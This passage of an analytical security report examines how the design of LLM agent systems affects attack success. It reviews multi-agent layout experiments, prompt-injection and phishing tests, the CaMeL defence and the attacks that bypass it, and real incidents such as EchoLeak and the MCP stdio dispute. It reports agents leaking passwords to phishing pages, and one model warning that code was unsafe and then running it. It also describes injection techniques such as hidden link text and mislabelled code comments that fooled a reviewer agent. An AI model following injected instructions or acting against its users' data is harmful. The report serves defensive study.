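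This evidence that architecture can influence coding errors is more specific than a correlation with tangled files. But it comes from examples and lacks a comparison group of similar programs that had central checks from the start. It suggests a plausible mechanism for AI-based systems, whose tools may also repeat the same checks in many places. For instance, each of OpenClaw's 15 messaging adapters had its own code for deciding which senders to accept.

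The studies of file structure are harder to apply to the design flaws at issue in AI-based systems. Much of an AI-based system is ordinary code, so its bugs may well be concentrated in large, tangled files too. But the recruiting product could have small, independent files with no circular dependencies and still give its model too many permissions.

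## Whether changing only the design changes how often attacks succeed

Real products differ in their models, code and design, so counting their vulnerabilities cannot show how much each one contributes. To isolate the effect of design, a tester can build two versions of a product that differ only in how their parts connect, run the same tasks and attacks on both, and compare how often the attacks succeed. Any difference too large to be chance then comes from the design. If the tester also changed the model, the difference could come from the model's training instead, and this effect could be large. In the earlier browser test, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 27% across four models on identical tasks.

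Several experiments have found that a system's architecture changes how likely the model is to follow a hidden instruction, often making it more likely. The earlier formula for the theft of salaries multiplied this probability by the probability of theft if the model follows the instruction, and architecture was expected to affect mainly the second.

### One agent or a team

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 layouts in three environments: web browsing, desktop computer use and coding. The attacker was the user, who openly asked for something harmful. The tests included 100 harmful tasks for the browser, 160 for code and 44 for the desktop, plus ordinary tasks to check that each layout still worked. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ran in all three environments, and four other models ran in one or two. Some of the same researchers later built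 ORBIT.

In the simplest layout, one agent had every tool. In most of the others, an orchestrator agent planned the work and passed instructions to a single executor or to several specialists. With four browser specialists, for example, one could only open pages and another could only fill in forms. The two layouts without an orchestrator were a chain, in which four specialists worked in a fixed order, and a mesh, in which they handed work to each other freely. The table shows how many harmful tasks GPT-4o completed in nine of the layouts. The last column gives ordinary browser tasks for comparison.

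| Layout | Harmful, browser | Harmful, code | Harmful, desktop | Ordinary, browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 92.9% |
| One executor, rough plan | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 83.3% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% | 92.9% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% | 92.9% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% | 95.2% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% | 97.6% |
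| Four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% | 95.2% |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 81.0% |

The rise from 10% to 38% in the browser is far too large to be chance. The fall to 3% is a difference of only seven tasks, so it could be chance. The designs with specialists also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the single agent, so a developer who tested only for usefulness would have picked one of the more dangerous designs.

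Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to the way an orchestrator splits a request among specialists. Opening an account in someone else's name is plainly wrong, but each specialist sees only one step, such as going to a page, typing a name or clicking a button, and that step looks harmless by itself. Consistent with this explanation, the specialists refused only 2% to 5% of the browser tasks.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator still receives the full request. GPT-4o refused at least 82% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage when it directed a single executor, but at most 45% when it directed specialists. Something about dividing up the work seems to have made the model less likely to check whether the work should be done. The orchestrator's instructions also differ between layouts, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their wording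 from the effect of dividing the labour.

In the coding tests, every team did worse against attacks than the single agent, and the chain did worst. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in that order. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a request for malware looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The mesh did well in the browser tests, perhaps because each agent could see the whole goal, but it also completed the fewest ordinary tasks.

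The remaining four layouts gave agents access to their own earlier reasoning or to everyone's full history. Sharing the full history reduced the share of harmful tasks completed from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding mesh, but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% when an orchestrator directed four coding specialists. It made almost no difference in the browser, and no layout was safest everywhere.

The desktop results are weak evidence about GPT-4o because it completed only one of 50 ordinary desktop tasks as a single agent and none in any team. Its low rates for harmful tasks may partly reflect inability. GPT-5.4 was more capable, completing 42% of the ordinary tasks alone. Its rate for harmful tasks was 11.4% alone and between 6.8% and 15.9% in teams (three to seven of 44 tasks).

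The layout mattered much less for models that reliably refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any layout, whereas Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists.

Hagag and colleagues found a similar pattern in ORBIT with another Qwen model. It completed 17% of the harmful browser tasks alone, 36% under an orchestrator and 22% in a mesh. The 19-point rise under an orchestrator has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 31 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 5% or below throughout. The choice of model mattered more than the layout in this test, although the researchers don't claim this holds in general. ORBIT uses the same collection of harmful browser tasks as the April study and has the same lead researchers, so it is not an independent replication.

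### When the attacker is a stranger

An outsider who plants text for an AI system to read, such as a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, is a different problem from a user who asks for malware. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested attacks by an outsider who controls only web content. They compared a single agent with a team of agents, keeping the model, the user's task, the browser and the overall set of tools the same.

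In the phishing test, the user asks the system to reply to an email and visit the link in it. The link leads to a copy of Amazon's login page at a different address, and the attack succeeds if the system enters the user's saved Amazon password there. The single agent can read saved passwords itself. In the team, a dispatcher assigns the work to specialists, and only a credential manager can read the passwords.

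Across 288 runs, three of the four models leaked the password at least 92% of the time in both designs. The fourth, GPT-5.4, leaked the full login in 11% of 36 single-agent runs and 69% of 36 team runs. These figures combine three conditions. In the condition without added security instructions or an extra reasoning step, GPT-5.4 leaked the login in none of 12 single-agent runs and 11 of 12 team runs.

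Dividing access among the team's agents did not help, because nothing checked the request at the boundary between them. The team's design is better on paper, since it follows least privilege and keeps the passwords with one agent, the credential manager. But that agent supplied them whenever another agent requested them, which made it a confused deputy. The request had already passed from the email agent to the shopping agent, and the credential manager was told that a page needed an Amazon login but not that the page came from a stranger's email. A web browser's password manager, by contrast, checks the page's address against the one it saved. Malla and Siby call for controls like this that don't depend on the model, but they did not test any.

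The phishing result also shows that a model that recognizes harmful requests can still be sensitive to the design around it. GPT-5.4's training kept it at 4% or below in every browser layout when the user asked for something plainly wrong. But in the phishing test, where the user's request was innocent and each step looked routine, the same model became much less safe when it worked as a team.

In another test, an online shop returned an error at checkout, and a forum post by the attacker recommended a fix that involved uploading session data, which keeps a user logged in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the data in 6% of runs as a single agent and 58% as a team, whereas GPT-5.2 leaked it less often as a team (47%) than as a single agent (75%). Malla and Siby read the logs and found that most of the GPT teams' failures to leak came from an agent wrongly concluding that it lacked a tool. A team that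 makes this mistake would probably fail at its user's tasks too, so its lower rate is not a sign of better security.

Security instructions also worked better for single agents in this test. Adding them reduced leaks to zero for three of the four models working alone, but for only one of the four working in a team.

Another attack works only on teams of agents. Two malicious websites cause a pair of agents to hand the same task back and forth until the program crashes. This succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team design creates this vulnerability, because a single agent has no other agent to hand the task to. The crash also depends on how CrewAI, the framework running the agents, tracks unfinished handovers, and its developers might be able to fix that without changing the team.

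### Two ways to connect tools

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for an agent to reach its tools. With function calling, the agent's own program holds the tool descriptions and runs the tools. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a separate server runs them. They tried 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models with tools from finance and healthcare. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.59% with MCP.

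That overall difference hides two opposite results:

| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary software around the model | 87.98% | 57% |
| The model itself, for example by prompt injection | 59% | 68.28% |

The overall rates match these figures if about half of the attacks had each kind of target. With a different mix, the ranking could change. If *w* is the share of attacks on ordinary software, the two designs are equally vulnerable when

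87.98*w* + 59(1 − *w*) = 57*w* + 68.28(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* ≈ 0.23. If fewer than 23% of the attacks had targeted ordinary software, MCP would have come out worse. A firm should therefore care less about the overall figures than about which attacks it expects.

Many of the scenarios also assume an attacker who can already change the system's instructions, intercept its messages or add a tool. An applicant who can only upload a CV can do none of these. The attacks in the row for attacks on the model are closer to what that applicant could do, and MCP did worse there.

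The figures are also inconsistent. Gasmi and colleagues give the success rates for simple attacks as 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP in one place, but as 45.3% and 38.7% in another, which reverses their ranking. They also report that attacks with more steps succeed more often, reaching 91–96% with five steps. But their formula multiplies the chances of success at each step, so adding a step could never raise the result. Either the longer attacks began differently, or the model that judged the attempts gave credit for partial success. The study supports the conclusion that different ways of connecting tools expose different weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that MCP is safer.

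### Adding a reviewer

A designer can also add a part to catch what the others miss. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) tests this with agents that write short programs. The attacker already has access to the agents' code and inserts a function that sends a password file to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the function is still in the finished program.

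In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the attacker put the function back after every revision. The attack succeeded every time against a coding agent alone and against a coding agent with a tester. Adding a reviewer cut the success rate to 6.71%. With two small models, Code Llama and Mistral, the rate stayed at about 95%.

The 100% rates follow from the set-up, because the attacker acts after the coder has finished and the tester cannot stop a program from being delivered. The fall to 6.71% therefore measures how well GPT-4.1-mini notices an obviously malicious function, even without instructions to look for security problems. The same layout with a weaker model provided almost no protection. Under repeated attack, the reviewer also raised the number of calls to the model from 350 to 1,153 for 164 programming problems.

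Bowers and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with a security agent that inspected only the final program. This stopped the basic attack with GPT-4.1-mini and took just one extra call per problem. The attackers then added a comment with examples of malicious code, most of them falsely labelled as safe, which raised the success rate from 0% to 71.95%.

The security agent was positioned to stop the attack, but it was a language model reading text that the attacker had written. Any design in which a second model judges each request has the same weakness. The comment would not have affected a check in ordinary code, such as one that blocks the finished program from connecting to unknown addresses.

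### A claim about structure

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the importance of architecture. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, they conclude that how often attacks succeed depends on how a system of agents is structured and hardly at all on the model. They ran four types of attack, with three models, on a system of ten agents in five layers, from an orchestrator to a final validator.

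Success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points between types of attack but, according to the researchers, by no more than 7 points between models. They infer that structure matters about four times as much as the model. However, they kept the structure the same in every run, so they were comparing the effect of the model with the effect of the type of attack, and some attacks can be easier than others in any structure.

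The types of attack also had different definitions of success. A prompt injection counted if it passed through at least two handovers without being flagged. An attack on the plan counted if the agents followed less than half of the plan. Some of the 25-point gap may come from these different definitions. The 7-point figure is also doubtful, because the reported rates for prompt injection range from 61% to 72% across the models, a gap of 11 points.

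Bappy and colleagues support their conclusion with a formula that defines an attack's chance of success as the probability that a message between two agents breaks a security rule. The formula has no term for the model, so they conclude that replacing the model leaves the result unchanged. But the model writes the messages, so one that refuses to pass on an injected instruction produces different messages and therefore a different probability.

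They may still be right that missing checks between agents are the main problem. They could have tested this by adding a check between two of the layers and repeating the attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a similar comparison. It lists 14 ways to attack a system of six agents and adds four architectural defences, which together cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. This is much better evidence that structure matters, although the combined figure does not show which defences caused the drop.

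### CaMeL

Most of these layouts were designed to get work done, and their effect on security was incidental. CaMeL, the research system from Google and ETH Zurich mentioned earlier, was designed for security. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on the dual LLM pattern and adding ordinary code to control what passes between the two models.

Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to read a CV, find an interviewer in the same field and email the applicant an invitation. Following the descriptions in *ToolFence* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request like this:

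1. A privileged model receives only the recruiter's request. It writes a short program that opens the CV, extracts the applicant's field and email address, looks up an interviewer and sends the invitation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It allows only a restricted set of operations.
3. When the program needs a fact from the CV, a quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns a structured value, such as an email address.
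4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and how the system may use it. Anything computed from that value carries the label too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tool, its inputs and their labels with a security policy, and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

Separating the two models protects the order of actions. A hidden instruction in the CV to search for salaries has no effect, because the program has no such step and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The labels and policies protect the data. The hidden instruction might still cause the quarantined model to return a different email address, but a policy could forbid sending staff data to any address that came from a CV.

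Because CaMeL labels individual values, it is also less restrictive than the permission check in the earlier comparison of three designs. Under that check, the assistant lost access to staff records as soon as it opened a CV. CaMeL can still search the records afterwards, because the search was part of the recruiter's request.

### How well it works and what it costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure on this benchmark than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools in advance, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

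*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models, using both AgentDojo's fixed attacks and newly generated ones. Attack success rates against either defence were mostly below 3% and never above 6.4%. Without a defence, 50.4% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no attack under way, agents using one of the defences completed between about 26% and 67% of their tasks, depending on the model and the defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% without a defence.

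*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with its policies switched on and off. CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but the share of tasks it completed fell sharply. Some injections succeeded when the policies were off. The loss of usefulness depends heavily on how strict the policies are, which may help explain why *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes it as comparatively modest. Much of the protection also depends on the policies, so a firm that installs CaMeL still has to decide which data flows to allow.

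In two of the successful attacks in these runs, the privileged model undid the protection that the design was meant to provide. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the model wrote a program that went through the instructions and called the matching tool for each. The program did what the user asked, but it let whoever wrote the file control the agent's actions, and only the policies could have stopped it.

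CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* found that it took significantly longer than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

In ORBIT, Hagag and colleagues tested a simpler dual LLM design, in which the quarantined model summarizes whatever the tools return. Teams of coding agents using this design solved 9.2 percentage points fewer of their assigned problems (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0), probably because the summaries left out useful details. The design made no measurable difference to requests for malware, which is to be expected because those requests came from the user and not from outside text. The researchers did not report how well the design stopped prompt injection, which is its purpose.

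### What gets past CaMeL

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed, and the attacker had altered the document. CaMeL's developers had excluded such cases from the attacks it was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a success. The same kinds of case remained in three other systems that track data flow. The paper suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach. When the user wants the agent to act on a stranger's words, knowing their source does not settle whether the agent should do so.

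The recruiting product's scores have the same problem. CaMeL cannot stop a hidden line of text from raising a score, because the false score has the correct format and label, and the recruiter asked for a score.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports another attack that bypasses CaMeL. The attack manipulates the inputs to the planned tool calls without changing their order. Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent this, and the plan-then-execute pattern has the same weakness. Protection again depends on whether a policy covers the manipulated input.

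Researchers have started to extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies check each tool call as it happens and have no natural way to express rules about a whole run. For instance, the recruiting firm might require that every invited applicant eventually receives a confirmed time, a rule that no single call breaks. To express such rules, *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

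*Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts the design for teams of agents, where text planted in one agent's database can reach another agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* compares CaMeL with a system called RANDORI and reports near-perfect security for RANDORI with no loss of usefulness on the same kind of test. If that holds up on other tasks, this kind of protection doesn't require the large loss of usefulness seen in CaMeL's strictest setting.

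### From test systems to products

The experiments that held the model fixed leave little doubt that design can change how often attacks succeed, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. How far a result applies to a product depends on how the design changed the success rate.

When the effect comes from a model's reaction to its role, the numbers are unlikely to carry over to another model. An orchestrator with four specialists was among the worst layouts for GPT-4o in the browser. In the coding tests it completed fewer harmful tasks than the basic chain or mesh, and it hardly affected GPT-5.4 in either environment. A firm that replaces its model would have to measure the effect again. None of the layout experiments used models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Sol, and newer models may react differently.

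A check in ordinary code should carry over better. If an interpreter blocks staff data from being sent to an address taken from a CV, it will do so whichever model the firm uses. But the check has to cover every route data can leave by, which is easier on a benchmark with a few dozen tools than in a company whose software has grown for years.

The attack success rates are a poor guide to how often attacks on real products succeed. In the phishing test, the user's own request sent the agent to the attacker's page in all 288 runs. In practice, many malicious emails never reach an agent, and a product may have a spam filter or a person who approves logins. Hagag and colleagues left dedicated safeguards such as monitoring agents out of their April study, so their layouts may look more dangerous than similar products would be. But the rates could also be too low, because most of the attacks were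 fixed in advance. Bowers and colleagues' security agent looked perfect until someone wrote an attack specifically for it, and real attackers can do the same.

The researchers also chose the designs they compared, so their results can show that giving passwords to an agent that trusts other agents is dangerous, but not how many developers have done it.

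## Whether weaknesses and failures in real systems trace back to design

Evidence about real products comes from audits, vulnerabilities that researchers disclose, and attacks. An audit can show that developers built something insecure, but only an attack can show that the insecurity led to harm. In each case, it helps to ask whether a different design alone would have prevented the problem, and what else contributed.

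### Two company products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of attacks that an IBM Research team made in 2025 to find weaknesses in two proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and one might expect companies with formal security reviews to build more secure ones.

The first product is an assistant that helps developers fix bugs on GitHub. When the owner of a code repository puts a special tag on a bug report, the assistant reads the report and its comments, inspects a copy of the code and proposes a fix. It can also run a short list of terminal commands. In a public repository, almost anyone can write a bug report.

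The testers hid instructions inside an empty link, which GitHub displays as blank space. The owner saw a harmless report, but the assistant read the raw text. Two of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked on the machine hosting the assistant. From there they could reach cloud storage containing copies of other repositories that used the product.

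Better isolation would have protected the other repositories even if the model had followed every hidden instruction. It would not have stopped a second attack, in which a stranger files a bug report with an invented error message. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, and it could even change its own copy of the code to match. The proposed fix could then damage a working program. The assistant is meant to act on strangers' bug reports, so protection against this attack depends on how well the model assesses reports and how carefully the owner reviews the fix.

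The second product lets users build their own chat agents, with tools that run Python code. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent. But the code ran in an environment that could connect to any outside address, contained security certificates, and kept data from earlier sessions that another user might read. In one test, the model generated a warning that the requested code might be unsafe, then ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run code without involving the model, so better training could not have prevented them from doing so.

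Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what they had relied on for security. The GitHub assistant's developers said that an owner who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a report can contain instructions that GitHub does not display, and an owner can hardly consent to those. The developers had also written lists of allowed and forbidden commands. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how the lists interacted, but in both, the software compared text and could not determine what a permitted command would do.

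The developers had also relied on cloud security that had worked well for earlier applications. Its monitoring checked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, but the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. This is a design flaw in the sense used here, because the monitoring worked as specified, but the specification did not cover a program that outsiders could direct.

The tests are good evidence that flawed designs create vulnerabilities in commercial products, even after formal review, but much weaker evidence that a lack of guidance led to the flaws. Eykholt and colleagues do not report what the developers had read, and OWASP had been recommending limited privileges and checks outside the model since 2023. Eykholt and colleagues also don't explain why they chose these two tests from the many their team carries out, and a test that finds serious problems makes a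 better paper than one that finds none.

To judge whether agent security had improved since 2025, the researchers examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 rather than retesting the two products. They found several layers of defence, including lists of approved contacts and sandboxes for tools. But OpenClaw's main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges, so an injected instruction could in theory switch off the other defences. The researchers attribute this weakness to the agent's power to act as its user, and distinguish it from both coding bugs and design oversights. Because OpenClaw is a different product from a different developer, the comparison is weak evidence of whether agents in general have become safer.

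### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Pirch and colleagues tested the four open-source assistants mentioned earlier with 16 attacks. They picked the most popular project in each of four categories and used the recommended settings where possible. The attacker could either send the agent messages or get the user to install a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to a particular agent.

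| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's own code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
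| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The results largely depended on which protections each agent had. None of the four agents properly separated the data of different tasks and users, and all of them let one user extract another's conversations. All four could also be made to message people they had no reason to contact. NemoClaw's sandbox and network filter blocked most attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets. But the sandbox contains an ordinary copy of OpenClaw, so NemoClaw protected its users from each other no better than OpenClaw did.

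Nanobot's perfect score against attacks on its code, settings and secrets slightly overstates its security, because Pirch and colleagues followed its documentation and turned on the sandbox, which is off by default.

The choice of model mattered less than it did in ORBIT. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model, and the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most still worked, though some had to be reworded first. Only the theft of another user's data failed, with GPT-5.5, within the researchers' budget. A stronger model might therefore make some attacks harder, but the system would still lack separation between users.

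Some of the weaknesses were plain bugs. OpenClaw's audit tool, for example, checks new skills for a dangerous function but misses it if the opening bracket is on the next line. Pirch and colleagues blame OpenClaw's poor results partly on immature code and on gaps between its documented security plans and what its developers had built. Small mistakes also exposed IronClaw's settings and NemoClaw's standing instructions, even though both agents had suitable sandboxes.

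Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses. For instance, each user could have a separate store and workspace, and the agent could be allowed to add to its logs but not rewrite them. But they also conclude that some abilities of agents remain "insecure by design". The clearest example in their analysis is the mixing of data and instructions in one token stream.

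Pirch and colleagues chose the agents before they knew the test results, which makes this better evidence than a collection of reported failures. But they deliberately studied a risky class of product and left out hosted assistants and coding agents, which usually run under tighter control. The sample was also small. Even if the four agents had been picked at random from their class, all four could have a serious weakness when only about half of the class does.

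### EchoLeak and the Git settings

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The attack started with an email from outside the company. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the system retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model then put confidential details into the address of an image, which the employee's browser fetched without the employee having to click on anything.

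The attack was possible because Copilot's design put a stranger's text and confidential data into one token stream, but it also required several other failures. The model had to follow the instructions in the stranger's text, and the software that removes outside links from answers had to miss one way of writing them. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass the request on to the attacker.

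A different design alone could have prevented EchoLeak. Refusing to load any image named in an answer would have blocked this route for leaking data, with little loss of function. Keeping outside email away from internal documents would have given broader protection, but it would also have stopped Copilot from checking a supplier's email against the contract. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a vulnerability, not of a security failure.

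Attackers can exploit some vulnerabilities in AI products without fooling the model. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, reads settings from the folder it is working in, and some settings can name a program for Git to run. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported eight flaws that let a folder received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched when the article appeared.

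The agents were all designed to treat a folder's settings as being as trustworthy as the person who opened it. Programmers can repair each agent locally, as they would fix a bug, for example by making it ignore the dangerous settings. But running Git in a sandbox without access to passwords or the network would have limited the damage even if the developers hadn't known about those settings.

### Who should check the command

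The most public argument over whether a weakness in AI software is a design flaw concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An AI application can connect to an MCP server on the same computer by starting the server as a new program. The developer gives the official software kit a command, the kit runs it, and the application and server then exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. Developers call this arrangement "stdio".

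In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this arrangement a critical vulnerability and "an architectural design decision". The kit runs any command it receives, and reports an error only afterwards if the command did not start an MCP server. Any product that lets outsiders fill in the command therefore lets them run programs on its computer. OX says it ran commands on six live services and reported more than 30 problems to various projects. It lists ten vulnerable products, with nine entries rated critical. Only three had a patch when OX published the list.

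OX also cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. These figures may reflect how widely developers use the kit, but they do not measure how many products let a stranger supply a command. OX sells software that detects this mistake, so it benefits if customers think the problem is large.

Anthropic's side of the argument is harder to document. According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the design, called it a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the input. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic itself put on record was "expected". Anthropic had made no separate public statement and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

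The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's *Security Best Practices* describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". The project's security policy adds that stdio is not a sandbox and that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that the makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two frameworks that build on the official kit, take a similar position.

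This is a reasonable defence, because the function exists to start programs and most programming languages have a similar one that nobody considers a vulnerability. The kit also cannot distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. OX's best reply is that developers kept making the same mistake and nothing in the kit warned them. Designers who can foresee a common mistake by developers can often make it harder to commit.

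A change to the kit would have helped some of the products that OX Security examined more than others. The middle column below follows OX's technical account.

| Product | How an attacker's command reached the kit | Effect of a safer default in the kit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letta, a service for building agents | The web page offered only remote servers, but the service behind it also accepted local ones | Could have stopped the attack |
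| Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows | Any visitor could obtain a session and add a local server | Could have closed this route, but strangers would still have had a session |
| Flowise, a similar tool | The developers allowed only certain programs, but one of these could run any other command | Depends on whether the default was stricter than Flowise's own list |
| Windsurf, a code editor | Its agent could edit the file that lists the servers to start, without the user's approval | Could have limited the commands, but the agent could still have edited the file |

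OX proposed that the kit block risky programs by default, but Flowise had tried a list of approved programs and OX got around it in a single step. OX also proposed a setting that developers would have to switch on before the kit would run arbitrary commands. This would not stop a careless developer, but it would make the choice visible to the developer and to anyone reviewing the code. The strongest proposal was to let outsiders choose only from commands that the developer had written in advance. That would have protected Letta, but many products exist to let users connect servers that the developer has never heard of.

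Langflow also had a more basic problem that no change to MCP would have fixed. IBM, which owns Langflow, published a bulletin in October 2026 about automatic login, which was on by default. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that a visitor without an account could get a session with full administrative rights. Earlier fixes had shortened these sessions but had not stopped Langflow from issuing them.

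The dispute shows that a design decision can have several owners, each with a reason to leave the checking of commands to the next. The kit's maintainers leave it to the frameworks. LangChain leaves it to product developers, so its adapter passes commands through unchanged. Some of those developers rely on users to approve changes. Anthropic had also handed over the standard by the time of OX's report, so the decision was no longer formally Anthropic's alone.

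The kit's maintainers are best placed to change a default, because one change reaches every product that updates, while product developers are more likely to know where a command came from. Leaving that check to the developers alone is defensible when a few experts use the function, but less so when thousands of teams adopt it in a hurry.

The MCP project had recognized part of the problem before OX did. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed that any application offering one-click installation must show the user the exact command and ask for approval. The proposal is now final. Delimarsky argued that without explicit requirements, developers "may unknowingly create vulnerable installation flows". This is the same argument about missing guidance, made from within the project that had not provided it. It is a prediction rather than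 a measured result, however, and Delimarsky notes that the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already asked for consent. The rule also concerns programs on a user's own computer, so it does little for an online service such as Letta, where the attacker is the user.

The basic arrangement has not changed since OX's report. In the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) still has the application start the server as a new program, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to this. The best-practices page recommends sandboxing local servers but does not require it.

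The maintainers do repair what they regard as flaws in the kit. One flaw in the official Python version let a malicious server redirect a login and steal credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports fixes in two releases. But SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports an analysis by the internet company Akamai, which found that the July version of the specification removes older weaknesses such as session hijacking but leaves more security decisions to developers than before.

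Experienced organizations also get such decisions wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports a researcher's finding that five organizations had the same weakness in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. An outsider could make the server send requests for them, possibly to internal systems they couldn't reach directly. Web developers have known about this kind of mistake for many years. The repetition might mean that MCP makes the mistake easy to make, or that the mistake is common wherever a server fetches addresses for other people.

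### Ray: a documented choice that attackers used

Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI computations over many machines, is an example of a design that relies on its operators for protection. Anyone who can reach its interface for submitting jobs can give Ray code to run. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, chose to ship this interface without authentication and instructed operators in Ray's security documentation to run it on a trusted network and control access from outside. When security researchers registered the missing authentication as a vulnerability in 2023, Anyscale disputed it, arguing that Ray was working as intended.

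In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting the interface for about seven months. They had mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines and stolen passwords and access keys. Because Anyscale disputed the vulnerability, some security scanners did not warn operators about it. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which hijacked Ray machines looked for others to infect. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Many of these may never have been attacked, but operators had exposed them to the public internet despite the warning in the documentation.

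This is the clearest case of a design decision leading to a security failure. The attackers did not have to manipulate a language model or find a coding mistake. Most of them could not have submitted a job if Ray had required a password or an access token by default. The operators contributed by exposing the interface against Anyscale's advice, and Anyscale had some reason not to require a login, which is a nuisance for researchers on a private network. Ray's developers added token authentication in late 2025, but operators have to switch it on.

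Ray also weakens the argument about missing guidance, because the software's maker provided specific advice for free. Some operators may not have read it, while others may have exposed the interface by accident through a cloud setting. In either case, a safer default would probably have helped more than a clearer warning.

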